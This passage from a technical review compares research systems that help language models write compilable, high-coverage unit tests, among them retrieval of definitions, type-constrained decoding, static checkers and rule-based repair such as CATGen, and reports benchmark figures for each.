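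The comparison with DeepSeek-Coder alone gives clearer evidence that the definitions helped. Without RATester, the model's tests covered 19.57% of lines. Even ten attempts per function covered less than RATester's single attempt, which suggests that the model kept making similar mistakes without the definitions.

The lookups took less time than ChatUniTest's repairs. ChatUniTest needed 45.9 hours for the eight projects, while RATester needed between 25.6 and 28.7 hours, depending on the model. The models alone took 18 to 20 hours.

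Adding RATester's tests to the developers' own raised average line coverage from 56.49% to 60.98%. Nearly four-fifths of that gain came from frp and nps, whose own tests covered less than 3% of lines. In gin, where the developers' tests already covered 95.53% of lines, RATester added 0.04 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues tried RATester with three models of about 7 billion weights each, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The need for project information remains, however. When Le Quang and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with only the focal method and class signature in the prompt, an average of 57.4% of the tests compiled.

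### A wrong guess as a search query

An exact search for `AddParcel` finds nothing, but a search for similar names could find `Add`. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) uses this idea to correct invented calls. It extends TestPilot, which writes JavaScript tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across 12 projects, an average of 16.4% of TestPilot's tests failed because they called something that was not a function or tried to read a property of an undefined value. These errors usually indicate an invented call, but ordinary bugs can also cause them.

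De-Hallucinator first lists the project's real functions, classes and attributes. The model then drafts a test, and the tool runs it. If the test stops with one of the two errors, the tool uses embeddings to compare the calls in the draft with that list. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together for similar code. The tool adds the three closest matches to the prompt, and the model tries again, for up to three rounds.

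One draft for js-sdsl, a library of data structures, called an invented method, `push_front`, to add a number to the front of a list. The search found the real method, `pushFront`, and the model used it correctly in the next test. The draft was also meant to test adding a number at the back and removing one from each end, but the new test left out those operations.

The researchers limited De-Hallucinator to the number of tokens that TestPilot had used. They also tried a version that searches with both the original prompt and the draft. The figures below are averages. Statement coverage is the share of individual instructions that the passing tests executed.

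| | Passing tests | Statement coverage | Tests corrected after a suspected invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TestPilot | 64.8 | 32.1% | 19.3 |
| Search with the draft | 76.4 | 37.0% | 31.4 |
| Search with the original prompt and the draft | 66.3 | 33.7% | 43.2 |

Searching with the draft produced 17.9% more passing tests and raised coverage by 4.9 points, or 15.5% in relative terms. Also searching with the original prompt corrected invented calls in more tests but lost most of the gain in coverage. Eghbali and Pradel explain that the original prompt contains just one function signature, so the search has little to match against. The extra attempts may also have used tokens that the model could have used for other functions.

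Finding a similar name often failed to solve the problem. Of the 622 prompts that included search results from a draft, 26.8% led to a test without a suspected invention, and 16.7% led to one that passed.

### When more context means fewer tests

De-Hallucinator's tests covered the most code with three search results in the prompt, and coverage fell with five or ten. Too much information can lower coverage even when it is correct. Yang and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect in the 2024 experiment where they removed the class's other methods from the prompt. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

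| Model | Test classes that compile | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | −2.14 | +9.26 | +8.67 |
| CodeLlama 13B | −14.92 | +3.07 | +3.62 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | −6.42 | +4.04 | +5.23 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −11.42 | −0.65 | +2.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | −4.28 | +1.79 | +0.05 |

The models invented more calls, but the shorter prompt left them more of their limited space for tests. Each bad test also reduced coverage only slightly, because the researchers deleted faulty tests before measuring coverage.

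The compilation rate may be lower partly because the classes are larger, since one faulty test makes the whole class count as a failure. The average number of tests for each of the 778 focal methods rose from 4.7 to 7.0. If 90% of individual tests compiled in both cases and errors were independent, about 61% of classes with 4.7 tests would compile, but only 48% of those with 7. The rate would fall by 13 points with no change in how often the model made a mistake in a single test.

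By contrast, line coverage fell for all five models, by 3.34 to 9.28 points, when Yang and colleagues added examples of existing tests to the prompt. For each focal method, they searched the project for the most similar method and included that method and its tests. This gave an average of only 2.4 example tests per focal method, with an average length of 12.1 lines, whereas the models normally wrote about 6.9 tests of 5.6 lines each. The researchers conclude that the examples were too different from the tests the models were good at writing.

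Newer models have much larger context windows, so including a short class no longer leaves too little room for the answer. Walczak, Tomalak and Laskowski (2025), in *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation*, tested six models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on an unpublished Python class with twelve methods. With only the method signatures, 77–83% of tests ran without an exception, depending on the prompt style. With the full code, more than 99% did. Average branch coverage rose from 74–80% to 92–96%, and the models did not write fewer tests. Most of the gain in coverage came from adding the documentation to the signatures. The class is small and self-contained, so these results offer little guidance on how to choose context in a large project.

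### Looking up only the names that decide a branch

For larger projects, a system can use a language server more selectively. *LSPRAG* (Go, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nine-line method, `checkout`, that uses eight names from elsewhere. Only one of them, `isValid`, decides which branch runs. LSPRAG finds such names in the conditions of the method under test and gets their definitions and examples of their use from the language server. Unlike RATester, it does this before the model starts writing. CATGen, from *Context Matters* (2026), also gathers context in advance.

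LSPRAG then uses a language server to check the finished test for the errors an editor would normally show, and sends any it finds back to the model for up to five rounds of repair. The table shows GPT-4o's results on four of the six projects in the study.

| Project | Valid tests: no context | With context | With context and repair | Line coverage: no context | With context | With context and repair |
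|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (Python) | 56.58% | 77.99% | 85.15% | 23.56% | 42.30% | 48.10% |
| Commons CLI (Java) | 32.61% | 28.59% | 48.12% | 12.71% | 23.16% | 34.69% |
| Commons CSV (Java) | 35.69% | 54.45% | 90.90% | 39.16% | 76.05% | 78.33% |
| Cobra (Go) | 1.79% | 8.91% | 33.27% | 2.72% | 12.56% | 27.60% |

In Commons CLI, adding context made fewer tests valid but almost doubled line coverage. Yang and colleagues had also seen validity fall and coverage rise, but when they removed context. The reason is probably different here. The added definitions show how to reach particular branches, so the tests that did compile could cover more code.

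The gain in coverage from repair depended on how much the valid tests already covered. In Commons CSV, repair raised the share of valid tests by 36 percentage points but coverage by only 2. In Cobra, where fewer than one test in ten had been valid, repair raised that share by 24 points and more than doubled coverage.

EvoSuite's results on Commons CSV also show that generating only valid tests does not guarantee the highest coverage. Its tests were all valid but covered 69.70% of lines, while LSPRAG with DeepSeek-V3 covered 83.20%, although only 90.95% of its tests were valid. On Commons CLI, EvoSuite had higher line coverage than LSPRAG, 56.33% to 37.72%.

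Definitions can help correct only some errors. Go and colleagues collected 66,908 errors from generated tests in Java, Python and Go. About 29% involved misused members, types or constructors, where a definition could help. The largest group, at 42%, was names declared twice, and another 20% were import errors. Fixing these requires information about the rest of the file or how the project is organised.

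### Leaving the lookup to the model

A coding agent can decide for itself when to look up a name, instead of leaving that to RATester. Since version 0.20.0, gopls, the language server that RATester uses, has had an experimental feature that gives AI assistants direct access to some of its functions (Go project, *Gopls release v0.20.0 (Jul 2025)*, 2025).

Agents do not always use such tools when they have them. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave three Claude models both a language server and ordinary text search. The models used the language server for at most 6% of their searches when they had to find the file that needed changing, but for 45–57% when they had to list every place that called a function. In a pilot on 20 tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that an agent usually chose text search over an optional tool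 that maps which functions call each other.

Text search is often enough, but it can confuse different uses of the same name. In Xu's experiment on five functions, about a quarter of the calls that Claude Opus 4.8 listed with text search were wrong. When the model used only the language server, none of the calls it listed were wrong, but it missed about a third of the real ones.

The same confusion could hide an invented method in a test. In the Android example from Tileria and colleagues, the model called `setStreamType` on a builder that has no such method. A text search would find the real `setStreamType` on an older class, which could make the call look correct. A language server can work out the builder's type and report that the method is missing.

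## Type checks during and after generation

A language server can catch an invented method or parameter, but usually only after the model has written the call. A type checker can also run while the model is writing and block a wrong name before it is complete. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that adds types, in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*.

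### Rejecting a token

Their technique, type-constrained decoding, adds a check to every step of generation:

1. The model picks the next token in the usual way.
2. The checker adds the token to the program so far and works out whether any continuation could produce a complete program without syntax or type errors.
3. If one exists, the token stays. If not, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the system picks again from the rest.

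An ordinary compiler cannot do the second step, because it treats an unfinished program as an error. The checker keeps a list of the names declared so far and their types, and searches for operations that lead from the type of the unfinished expression to the type the program needs. In one exercise, the program had reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. CodeLlama next proposed `, 10)`, which would have passed the number unchanged. The checker rejected this, and the model wrote `.toString()` instead, which turns the number into text.

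An invented method can fail the same check partway through its name. Suppose that `Postage` is a TypeScript class and the checker knows its methods:

| Program so far | Next token | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `p.add` | `Parcel` | Rejected, because no member of `Postage` begins with `addParcel` |
| `p.add` | `(` | Accepted |
| `p.add(` | `"` | Accepted, because `p.add("1500".length)` would be valid |
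| `p.add(1500` | `, true` | Rejected, because `add` takes one argument |

This example is hypothetical, because the published checker covers only part of TypeScript and does not support user-defined classes.

In one case, CodeLlama began to call `.sort` on a single number from a list of numbers. Lists have a `sort` method but numbers don't, so the checker blocked the call. The model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding text operations such as `slice`, `split` and `reverse` without finishing the line. The code still did not compile. Mündler and colleagues found that loops like this caused most of the remaining compilation errors.

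### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

The researchers tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion weights, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming exercises. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated them from Python and repaired programs that did not compile. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so checking only the language's grammar would have prevented few of them.

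Type constraints more than halved the number of programs that failed to compile, from 540 to 211 out of 6,120 when the models wrote new functions, and from 1,273 to 604 in the repair task. The share of correct programs rose much less, except in repair. The first two columns of figures below are averages across the models and both sets of exercises, calculated from the published results.

| Task | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Average relative gain reported |
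|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function | 58.8% | 60.6% | 3.5% |
| Translate from Python | 74.0% | 77.2% | 5.0% |
| Repair a program | 31.6% | 39.1% | 37.0% |

The gain in the first task was small partly because only about 9% of the original programs failed to compile. Some of the others compiled but gave wrong answers, which a type checker cannot fix. The relative gain in repair was large because the weaker models started with low scores. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 11.6% to 20.9% on HumanEval.

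Because the checker did not cover all of TypeScript, the researchers kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints and used the checker only for a second attempt at the others. The constraints therefore could not break a program that already compiled. The study did not test a second attempt without constraints, which might have fixed some of the same errors.

### When the checker rejects valid code

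Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same checker on the same six models but left it on for every program. They generated about 100,000 programs at three temperatures, which are settings for how freely a model chooses among likely tokens. Without constraints, the models solved more exercises in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. These are some of the results at the lowest temperature:

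| Model and exercises | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 96.4% | 87.5% |

Qwen2.5, the strongest of the six, lost about 10 percentage points on both sets. It had few compilation errors to begin with, so the checker had little to correct.

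The checker's main problem was that it rejected some valid programs. One exercise was to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Gemma 2 2B wrote a correct solution that called `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this, but the checker does not recognise a function until the program has defined it. With constraints on, the checker blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The new program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other attempts, the same substitution sent the model into a loop.

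The original name was not a hallucination, but the checker replaced it with a real function that did the wrong job. The checker would have wrongly rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints.

Biagiola and colleagues also measured how far the constraints moved models' output from what they would normally write. At the lowest temperature, the constrained programs were significantly less probable, by the model's own estimates, in 22% of exercises on average. For Gemma 2 2B, programs that ran out of time were especially improbable. When both methods solved an exercise, their programs were almost equally probable.

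Training a model to write code that the checker accepts reduced the points it lost when its output was constrained. Qwen2.5's loss fell from 10.0 to 4.4 points on HumanEval and from 9.4 to 3.8 on MBPP. Gemma 2 2B's loss on HumanEval almost disappeared, but mainly because its unconstrained programs got worse after training.

The researchers used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, to test whether constraints can work when the checker accepts all valid code. With a complete grammar, Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 gained one percentage point, and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next stayed at 62.5%. When the researchers removed the optional space before an equals sign from the grammar, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell to 1.9% because it almost always ran out of time or tokens. Forbidding comments made no difference. The size of the effect therefore seems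 to depend on how often a model uses the forbidden feature.

The two TypeScript studies are compatible. The checker helped when it was used to retry programs that had failed, but did more harm than good when it constrained the generation of every program. Its gaps would matter even more for unit tests, because a test of a project's class usually needs both user-defined types, which the checker does not support, and imports, almost none of which it can handle.

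### Error messages in place of blocked tokens

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes several members of the 2025 team, comes closest to a reply. It acknowledges that blocking tokens can force a model into an improbable sequence. The model gets no explanation of why its choice was wrong, and it cannot go back to change an earlier line.

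Their new method, for the programming language Rust, gives the model an error message instead. Suppose it has written the start of a test:

```rust
fn heavy_parcel() {
    let mut p = Postage::new();
    let price = p.add_parcel(1500);
```

The tool makes a temporary copy of the unfinished code, adds a placeholder for the missing part and closes the function. The ordinary Rust compiler can then check the copy and report that `Postage` has no method called `add_parcel`. The model receives this message with its unfinished code and can correct the line before writing the rest.

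The tool ignores errors that later code could resolve, including calls to functions defined further down, so it would not repeat the `isPalindrome` mistake. The researchers proved that their method never rejects a program that the model could still complete in a simplified version of Rust, but they give only informal arguments for the full language.

The method doesn't need access to a model's probabilities, so it also works with closed models. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating C programs into Rust and on writing code for recently updated libraries. In most combinations of model and task, the early messages led to fewer compiler errors and more correct programs than messages about finished files did. *TreeCoder* (2025) also checks unfinished Rust programs, using the language server rust-analyzer. This raised the compilation rate on translated MBPP exercises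 from 63.8% to 88.3%.

### Checking finished Python code

Python is harder to check because programs often do not state the types of their values. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how many non-existent library features automatic tools could find in finished Python code. Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote the code for problems from DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench. Non-existent features appeared in 8.1–40% of responses, according to the abstract, though these figures are uncertain.

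They compared three static analysis tools, which read code without running it:

- Mypy checks code against type annotations, which are notes that state the type of a variable, parameter or result.
- Pyright also infers types where the code has no annotations.
- The researchers' own grammar is a set of rules for valid library calls, which a program extracts from the libraries' built-in documentation. It checks calls that start with a library's name or usual abbreviation, such as `np.` for NumPy.

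The baseline was to ask the language model o3-mini whether each program would run. The table shows what share of the programs with non-existent features each method flagged, as a range across the six models.

| | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Extracted grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

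The abstract's figure of 14–85% is Pyright's range. Mypy and the grammar sometimes found much less.

When Pyright checked BigCodeBench programs written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, only 28–34% of those it flagged contained an error. A system that discarded every flagged test could therefore lose many good ones.

### What static tools can and cannot find

A tool can also flag a bad program for the wrong reason, so the researchers judged whether a tool had found the real fault in the 200 cases they had read from each set of problems. They also estimated how many faults a better static tool could find.

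| Mypy and Pyright combined | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| A static tool could find | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The last row is an estimate based on human judgement, but it suggests a lot of room for improvement over the row above. Miranda-Pena and colleagues think most of the improvement would come from tracking how types change as a program runs. In pandas, for instance, similar operations can return a single column or a whole table, depending on the data.

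Type checkers miss some errors because their information about a library is incomplete. NumPy's `random.choice` picks from a one-dimensional list, but one program gave it a list of pairs. The function and its parameter are real, and Mypy and Pyright's type information did not specify the number of dimensions.

The grammar missed an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, in a call to `CountVectorizer`, a class that turns text into word counts. The program had imported the class directly, so the call did not start with the library's name. A tool that tracks imports could catch this error.

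Other errors depend on values that exist only when the program runs. For example, a static tool may detect that a variable holds a table, but not that a filter has removed all its rows. No check of the generated code could prevent failures caused by unclear tasks or faulty benchmark tests.

### Repairing the errors

Finding an error did not always help to fix it. The researchers asked o3-mini to repair the programs that had failed, with or without messages from Mypy or Pyright. Each cell below gives the share of DS-1000 programs that ran, followed by the share that were correct.

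| Original model | No repair | o3-mini alone | o3-mini with Pyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% / 47.7% | 85.3% / 49.3% | 82.1% / 48.7% |
| Claude 3 | 73.1% / 42.7% | 82.3% / 44.3% | 80.3% / 44.3% |
| Gemma2 2B | 47.2% / 5.9% | 77.9% / 9.7% | 57.8% / 7.6% |

Repair made many more programs run, but few of them became correct. Repair by o3-mini with Pyright's messages did no better than repair by o3-mini alone, perhaps because the messages are not useful when Pyright misses the real fault. On ODEX, the tools helped the closed models only slightly, if at all.

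On DS-1000, non-existent features made up a smaller share of errors after repair than before for all six models. On ODEX, their share rose for most models, and for Gemma2 2B with Pyright it went from 23.8% to 45.2%. The share can rise even if repair adds no new inventions, because it also goes up when repair fixes mainly other errors.

The researchers also used the grammar to block tokens while three small models were writing code. On ODEX, all three used fewer non-existent features. Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 6.0% to 4.4%, but its share of correct programs also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%. One DS-1000 task asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that marks each value with a line and a dot. Without the grammar, a model used `use_line_collection`, a parameter the function did not accept. With the grammar, the model used only real parameters, but none made the plot horizontal.

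### A valid call can still miss the branch

The TypeScript experiment and the Python study show that a checker with complete type information can guarantee that a method exists and accepts the given arguments, but that Python tools can do so only some of the time. Neither study measured test coverage. Such checks would save some tests that now fail to compile or run, but a valid call such as `p.add(900)` would still miss the branch for heavy parcels.

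In *LLM-based Unit Test Generation for Dynamically-Typed Programs*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured coverage. Their system, TypeTest, works out which type each parameter of a Python function needs and gives the model the matching class. It finds the type by looking at existing calls to the function, or by searching the project for a class with the methods and attributes the function uses.

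One example is `matches_variable`, a method from code2flow, a tool that draws diagrams of function calls. The method receives an object and calls that object's `point_to_node` method. If that call returns true, `matches_variable` compares the object's `token` with a stored value, and if the two match, its last line returns a result.

Without information about the type, the model wrote its own class, `MockVariable`, with a `point_to_node` method that did nothing. In Python, such a method returns `None`, which counts as false, so the test never got past the first check. The test asserted that the result was `None`, so it passed. Every name in the test existed, so a check for invented names would have found nothing wrong. When TypeTest supplied the project's real `Variable` class, the model wrote a test that reached the last line.

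On 125 Python modules, TypeTest with GPT-4o covered 76.8% of branches, compared with 67.5% for CODAMOSA and 62.0% for CoverUp. When the researchers replaced its type inference with Hityper, an existing tool, branch coverage fell by 10.5 percentage points. They report that the gain in coverage correlated most strongly with how often the inferred types were correct.

The study does not show how much of that gain came from preventing failed calls, because the right class also gives the test realistic behaviour, as in code2flow. On typesystem, however, TypeTest covered only 65.6% of branches, compared with 91.8% for CODAMOSA, possibly because TypeTest discards tests whose assertions fail, while CODAMOSA writes no assertions.

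*Seed&Steer* (2025) gives the model the beginning of a test that already compiles, to prevent compilation errors, and adds guidance about the branches to raise coverage. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 92.77% of its tests compiled, compared with 74.39% when the same model was prompted directly. The *Seed&Steer* tests covered 72.19% of branches.

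## Fixed scaffolding and rule-based repair: an industrial deployment

The usual remedy for a test that does not compile is a repair loop, in which the model receives the compiler's errors and tries again. Researchers at Tianjin University and Huawei Cloud used such a loop on company projects and then dropped it. Their paper, *Context Matters*, describes the replacement, CATGen, a system for Java in which the model writes only the test methods. Ordinary program code builds the rest of the test class and uses rules to correct errors.

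### How a repair loop works

An early example is ChatTester, which Yuan, Liu and colleagues presented in *No More Manual Tests?* (2023). They first asked GPT-3.5 to write one test for each of 1,000 Java methods, and only 42.1% of the tests compiled. About a seventh of the listed compilation errors (471 of 3,293) were about methods the compiler could not find. Errors about missing classes were four times as common, though some may have been caused by forgotten imports.

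ChatTester works as follows:

1. The model describes what the focal method is meant to do and then writes a test.
2. ChatTester compiles the test. If that fails, it reads the type of error, the line and the name involved from the compiler's message.
3. It searches the project for the class involved and extracts the signatures of its public methods.
4. The model receives these signatures and the error message, and corrects the test.
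5. The loop ends when the test compiles, or when too many rounds have failed to reduce the number of errors.

For `p.addParcel(1500)`, the third step would find the real methods of `Postage`, including `add`. If the model had invented the `Postage` class as well as the `addParcel` method, the search would find nothing.

On 100 further methods, ChatTester raised the share of tests that compiled from 39.0% to 73.3%, and the share that passed from 22.3% to 41.0%. The loop accounted for 22.6 of the 34.3 points gained in compilation, and the description step for the rest. A breakdown by number of repair rounds shows how little the later rounds achieved:

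| Repair rounds | Tests that compiled | Tests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 to 10 | 22 | 0 |

ChatTester repairs only compilation errors, because a failure when a test runs may be caused by a real bug. The late repairs therefore produced tests that compiled but still failed, and each round took about 30 seconds. The repairs raised branch coverage from 5.2% to 21.5% in one small project but only from 12.7% to 13.4% in another.

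Newer studies also find that most of the benefit of repeated repair comes early. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) tested repair loops on several programming tasks, including test generation, and found that most of the gains came in the first three or four rounds. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), every model made most of its repairs on the HumanEval programming exercises in the first round. Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually repaired 72.7% of its failed programs, while Llama 3.1 8B repaired 29.6%.

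### Fixed templates before the model

TestART, from Gu and colleagues, tries five fixed repairs before it asks the model for help:

- Add a missing import, after looking up the class in an index of the project and its libraries.
- Reverse an assertion, for example from "is true" to "is false".
- Replace the expected value with the value the program returned.
- Catch an exception that the test did not expect.
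- Catch an additional type of exception.

If the rule-based repairs fail, the model gets one attempt at repair. On 8,192 methods, repair raised GPT-3.5's passing rate from 49.91% to 78.55% and its branch coverage from 43.10% to 62.13%. Further rounds of generation, with feedback about uncovered branches, raised coverage to 69.40%.

More than half of the gain in the passing rate (16.0 of 28.6 points) came from fixing tests that already compiled. Some of these repairs change the test to match whatever the program does. If a bug made `add` charge 2 euros for a heavy parcel, TestART would change the expected price from 5 to 2, and the test would cover the branch and pass despite the bug. None of the five templates corrects an invented method.

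### Why the company projects needed something else

The CATGen paper found that the same errors kept returning when the prompt lacked facts about the project, and each round of repair used more time and tokens. A compiler can report that `addParcel` does not exist, but its message does not list the methods that do. ChatTester's search supplies some of the missing facts, but a test in a large company project also depends on the testing framework, the mocking library and the way the project connects its objects. A mistake in the test scaffolding, the code around the test methods, can stop every test in the class.

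Their main example is a method that sends a request to another service. In simplified form:

```java
boolean postForEntry(String uri, String action, String name)
        throws CommonException {
    try {
        reply = restTemplate.postForEntity(...);
    } catch (RestClientException e) {
        throw new CommonException(...);    // the request failed
    }
    if (reply == null) {
        throw new CommonException(...);    // there was no reply
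    }
    ...    // return true only if the result is "ok"
}
```

A test needs a mock of `restTemplate`, since it should not contact the real service. CATGen builds the test in four stages:

1. **Collect the context.** CATGen reads the class's fields, constructors and public methods, and the code of the methods that `postForEntry` calls. It finds the testing and mocking frameworks in the project's build file.
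2. **Build the test class.** A template for those frameworks supplies the imports, annotations, mocks and set-up code.
3. **Let the model write the test methods.** CATGen places the finished scaffolding at the start of the model's answer, so the model can only continue from it. In early trials, models that received the scaffolding as part of the request, including GPT-4, often changed it or left parts out.
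4. **Correct and extend the tests.** Fixed rules repair compilation errors. CATGen then looks for untested conditions, such as null checks, and writes extra tests for them without using the model.

For this example, the scaffolding looks roughly like this:

```java
@ExtendWith(MockitoExtension.class)
public class RestTemplateServiceTest {
    @Mock
    private RestTemplate restTemplate;

    @InjectMocks
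    private RestTemplateService restTemplateService;

    // the model's test methods go here
}
```

The annotations make Mockito, a Java mocking library, create the mock and place it inside the service. The model added one test in which the mock returns a reply and another in which the request fails. CATGen then added a test for a null value that the model had missed.

Correct scaffolding does not ensure that a test's assertion matches the reply it sets up. As printed in the paper, the test with a reply would compile but fail, because the reply has an empty body. This makes `postForEntry` return false, but the assertion expects true.

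### One rule for each common error

The researchers sorted the compilation errors into three groups: missing or wrong imports, references to things that do not exist, and incorrect set-up or use of a framework. Seven rules deal with them:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The test is in the wrong package | Use the package of the class under test |
| An import is missing or wrong | Look up the name and add the import if there is only one match |
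| A JUnit or Mockito annotation is wrong | Correct it to suit the framework |
| A name does not exist | Rewrite or remove the reference |
| A method name, parameter type or return type is wrong | Match it to the real signature |
| The test uses a private member | Reach it through reflection, a Java feature that can bypass the restriction |
| The test does not handle an exception | Declare the exception or add an assertion for it |

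An eighth rule adds a default assertion so that each test checks something. The rules run in a fixed order and never call the model.

For `p.addParcel(1500)`, CATGen could change the method name to `add` or remove the reference. Either repair may let the class compile, but only changing the name would cover the branch for heavy parcels. The paper does not report how often CATGen made each repair.

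### Results on eight company projects

The researchers and the company's engineers chose 183 methods from eight private Java projects, deliberately favouring difficult ones. More than half used at least three outside classes or methods. For the model-based tools, the table shows averages over nine open-weight models with about 7 to 33 billion weights each.

| Tool | Tests that compile | Tests that pass | Branch coverage |
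|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 75.80% | 44.21% | 34.56% |
| ChatUniTest | 51.70% | 30.24% | 26.74% |
| ChatTester | 55.88% | 35.85% | 29.75% |
| HITS | 51.02% | 32.93% | 36.33% |
| TELPA | 64.11% | 39.91% | 44.32% |
| RATester | 67.11% | 41.71% | 46.33% |
| CATGen | 91.83% | 54.63% | 63.92% |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 24.72–38.05% in compilation and 15.31–18.24% in branch coverage, but these ranges do not match its results. Compared with the five other model-based tools in the table, CATGen gained 24.7 to 40.8 percentage points in compilation and 17.6 to 37.2 points in branch coverage.

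This lead comes partly from the results with weak models. With Llama 3.1 8B, at most 22% of the other tools' tests compiled, compared with 83% of CATGen's. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, one of the strongest models in the study, CATGen led the best other tool by 15.2 points in compilation rate and 10.9 points in branch coverage.

Even with CATGen, 37% of all the tests compiled but did not pass.

### Which parts raised coverage

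The researchers removed parts of CATGen one at a time, using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The changes are in percentage points.

| Version | Tests that compile | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CATGen | 95.61% | 75.79% | 73.73% |
| Without fixed scaffolding | −3.04 | −16.37 | −10.28 |
| Without repair rules | −16.79 | −8.95 | −6.22 |
| Without extra tests | −1.96 | −10.51 | −9.51 |
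| Without all three | −38.88 | −30.63 | −24.00 |

The repair rules had the largest effect on compilation but the smallest on coverage. Removing the scaffolding reduced branch coverage by 10 points but hardly changed the compilation rate, probably because the rules repaired most of the resulting errors and a test class can compile even if it sets up its objects badly.

The extra tests contributed almost as much branch coverage as the scaffolding, although they have little to do with invented calls. Without them, CATGen would have covered 64.2% of branches, only slightly more than TELPA's 62.8% with the same model. Much of its lead over TELPA in branch coverage therefore came from simple tests for null values, empty text and exceptions.

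### Rules compared with repair by the model

To compare the two kinds of repair directly, the researchers ran CATGen's last stage on the unrepaired tests from three other tools.

| Tool | Compile: no repair | Compile: own repair | Compile: CATGen's last stage | Branches: own repair | Branches: CATGen's last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTester | 63.36% | 73.03% | 83.49% | 49.60% | 50.17% |
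| ChatUniTest | 59.05% | 71.06% | 80.04% | 46.78% | 56.20% |
| HITS | 65.30% | 67.68% | 85.28% | 56.45% | 63.70% |

In all three cases, CATGen's last stage produced more tests that compiled. But for ChatTester, a 10-point gain in compilation added less than one point of branch coverage. The coverage figures may also include the extra tests that CATGen writes in this stage, so they do not isolate the effect of repair. CATGen's rules have access to more project information than some of the loops do, which could explain part of their advantage.

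The difference in cost is clearer:

| Tool | Time to write | Time to repair | Tokens to write | Tokens to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTester | 2,805 s | 1,666 s | 432,000 | 459,000 |
| ChatUniTest | 1,601 s | 2,166 s | 234,000 | 857,000 |
| HITS | 2,972 s | 2,951 s | 459,000 | 799,000 |
| CATGen | 1,759 s | 77 s | 203,000 | 0 |

Repair used 79% of ChatUniTest's tokens and about half of ChatTester's. TELPA and RATester have no separate repair stage, but they used 612,000 and 735,000 tokens to write their tests. CATGen needed 51–69% less time and 67–84% fewer tokens than the other model-based tools.

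### Smaller gains on public projects

On four public projects from Defects4J, 92.40% of CATGen's tests compiled, and the tests covered 75.58% of branches. CATGen led the best other model-based tool by an average of 12.5 points in compilation and 6.0 points in branch coverage. The fairest comparison is with its leads of 15.2 and 10.9 points on the company projects, because those results came from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The gains were smaller on public code, but by less than a comparison with the headline figures would suggest.

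These projects consist mainly of calculations and depend little on outside frameworks, so there is less scaffolding to get wrong. Of EvoSuite's tests, 98.17% compiled, a higher share than CATGen's, but they covered only 53.08% of branches. CATGen had the highest mutation score, at 69.8%, compared with 62.4% for RATester.

The CATGen team built the system, helped to choose the company methods and ran the comparison, which included the team's own Java version of RATester. The team acknowledges that the chosen methods may favour tools designed to make tests compile. Confidentiality agreements prevent it from releasing the company code, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment. The team did not compare CATGen with coding agents such as Claude Code.

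### Starting from a test that compiles

*Seed&Steer* bases the opening of each test on EvoSuite's output instead of a template. EvoSuite writes tests for the class, and the system extracts a few examples that call the focal method successfully. The model uses these examples to write the set-up, without assertions. Once the set-up compiles, the model receives a description of what triggers each branch and completes the test. Both steps still include up to five rounds of repair.

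The researchers designed this approach after measuring how set-up affects ChatTester. They scored each method mainly by how many parameters it has and how many calls must come before it. For methods with low scores, 86.58% of tests compiled, compared with 10.72% for those with the highest scores. The score exaggerates this trend somewhat because the researchers gave more weight to the features that best predicted compilation failures.

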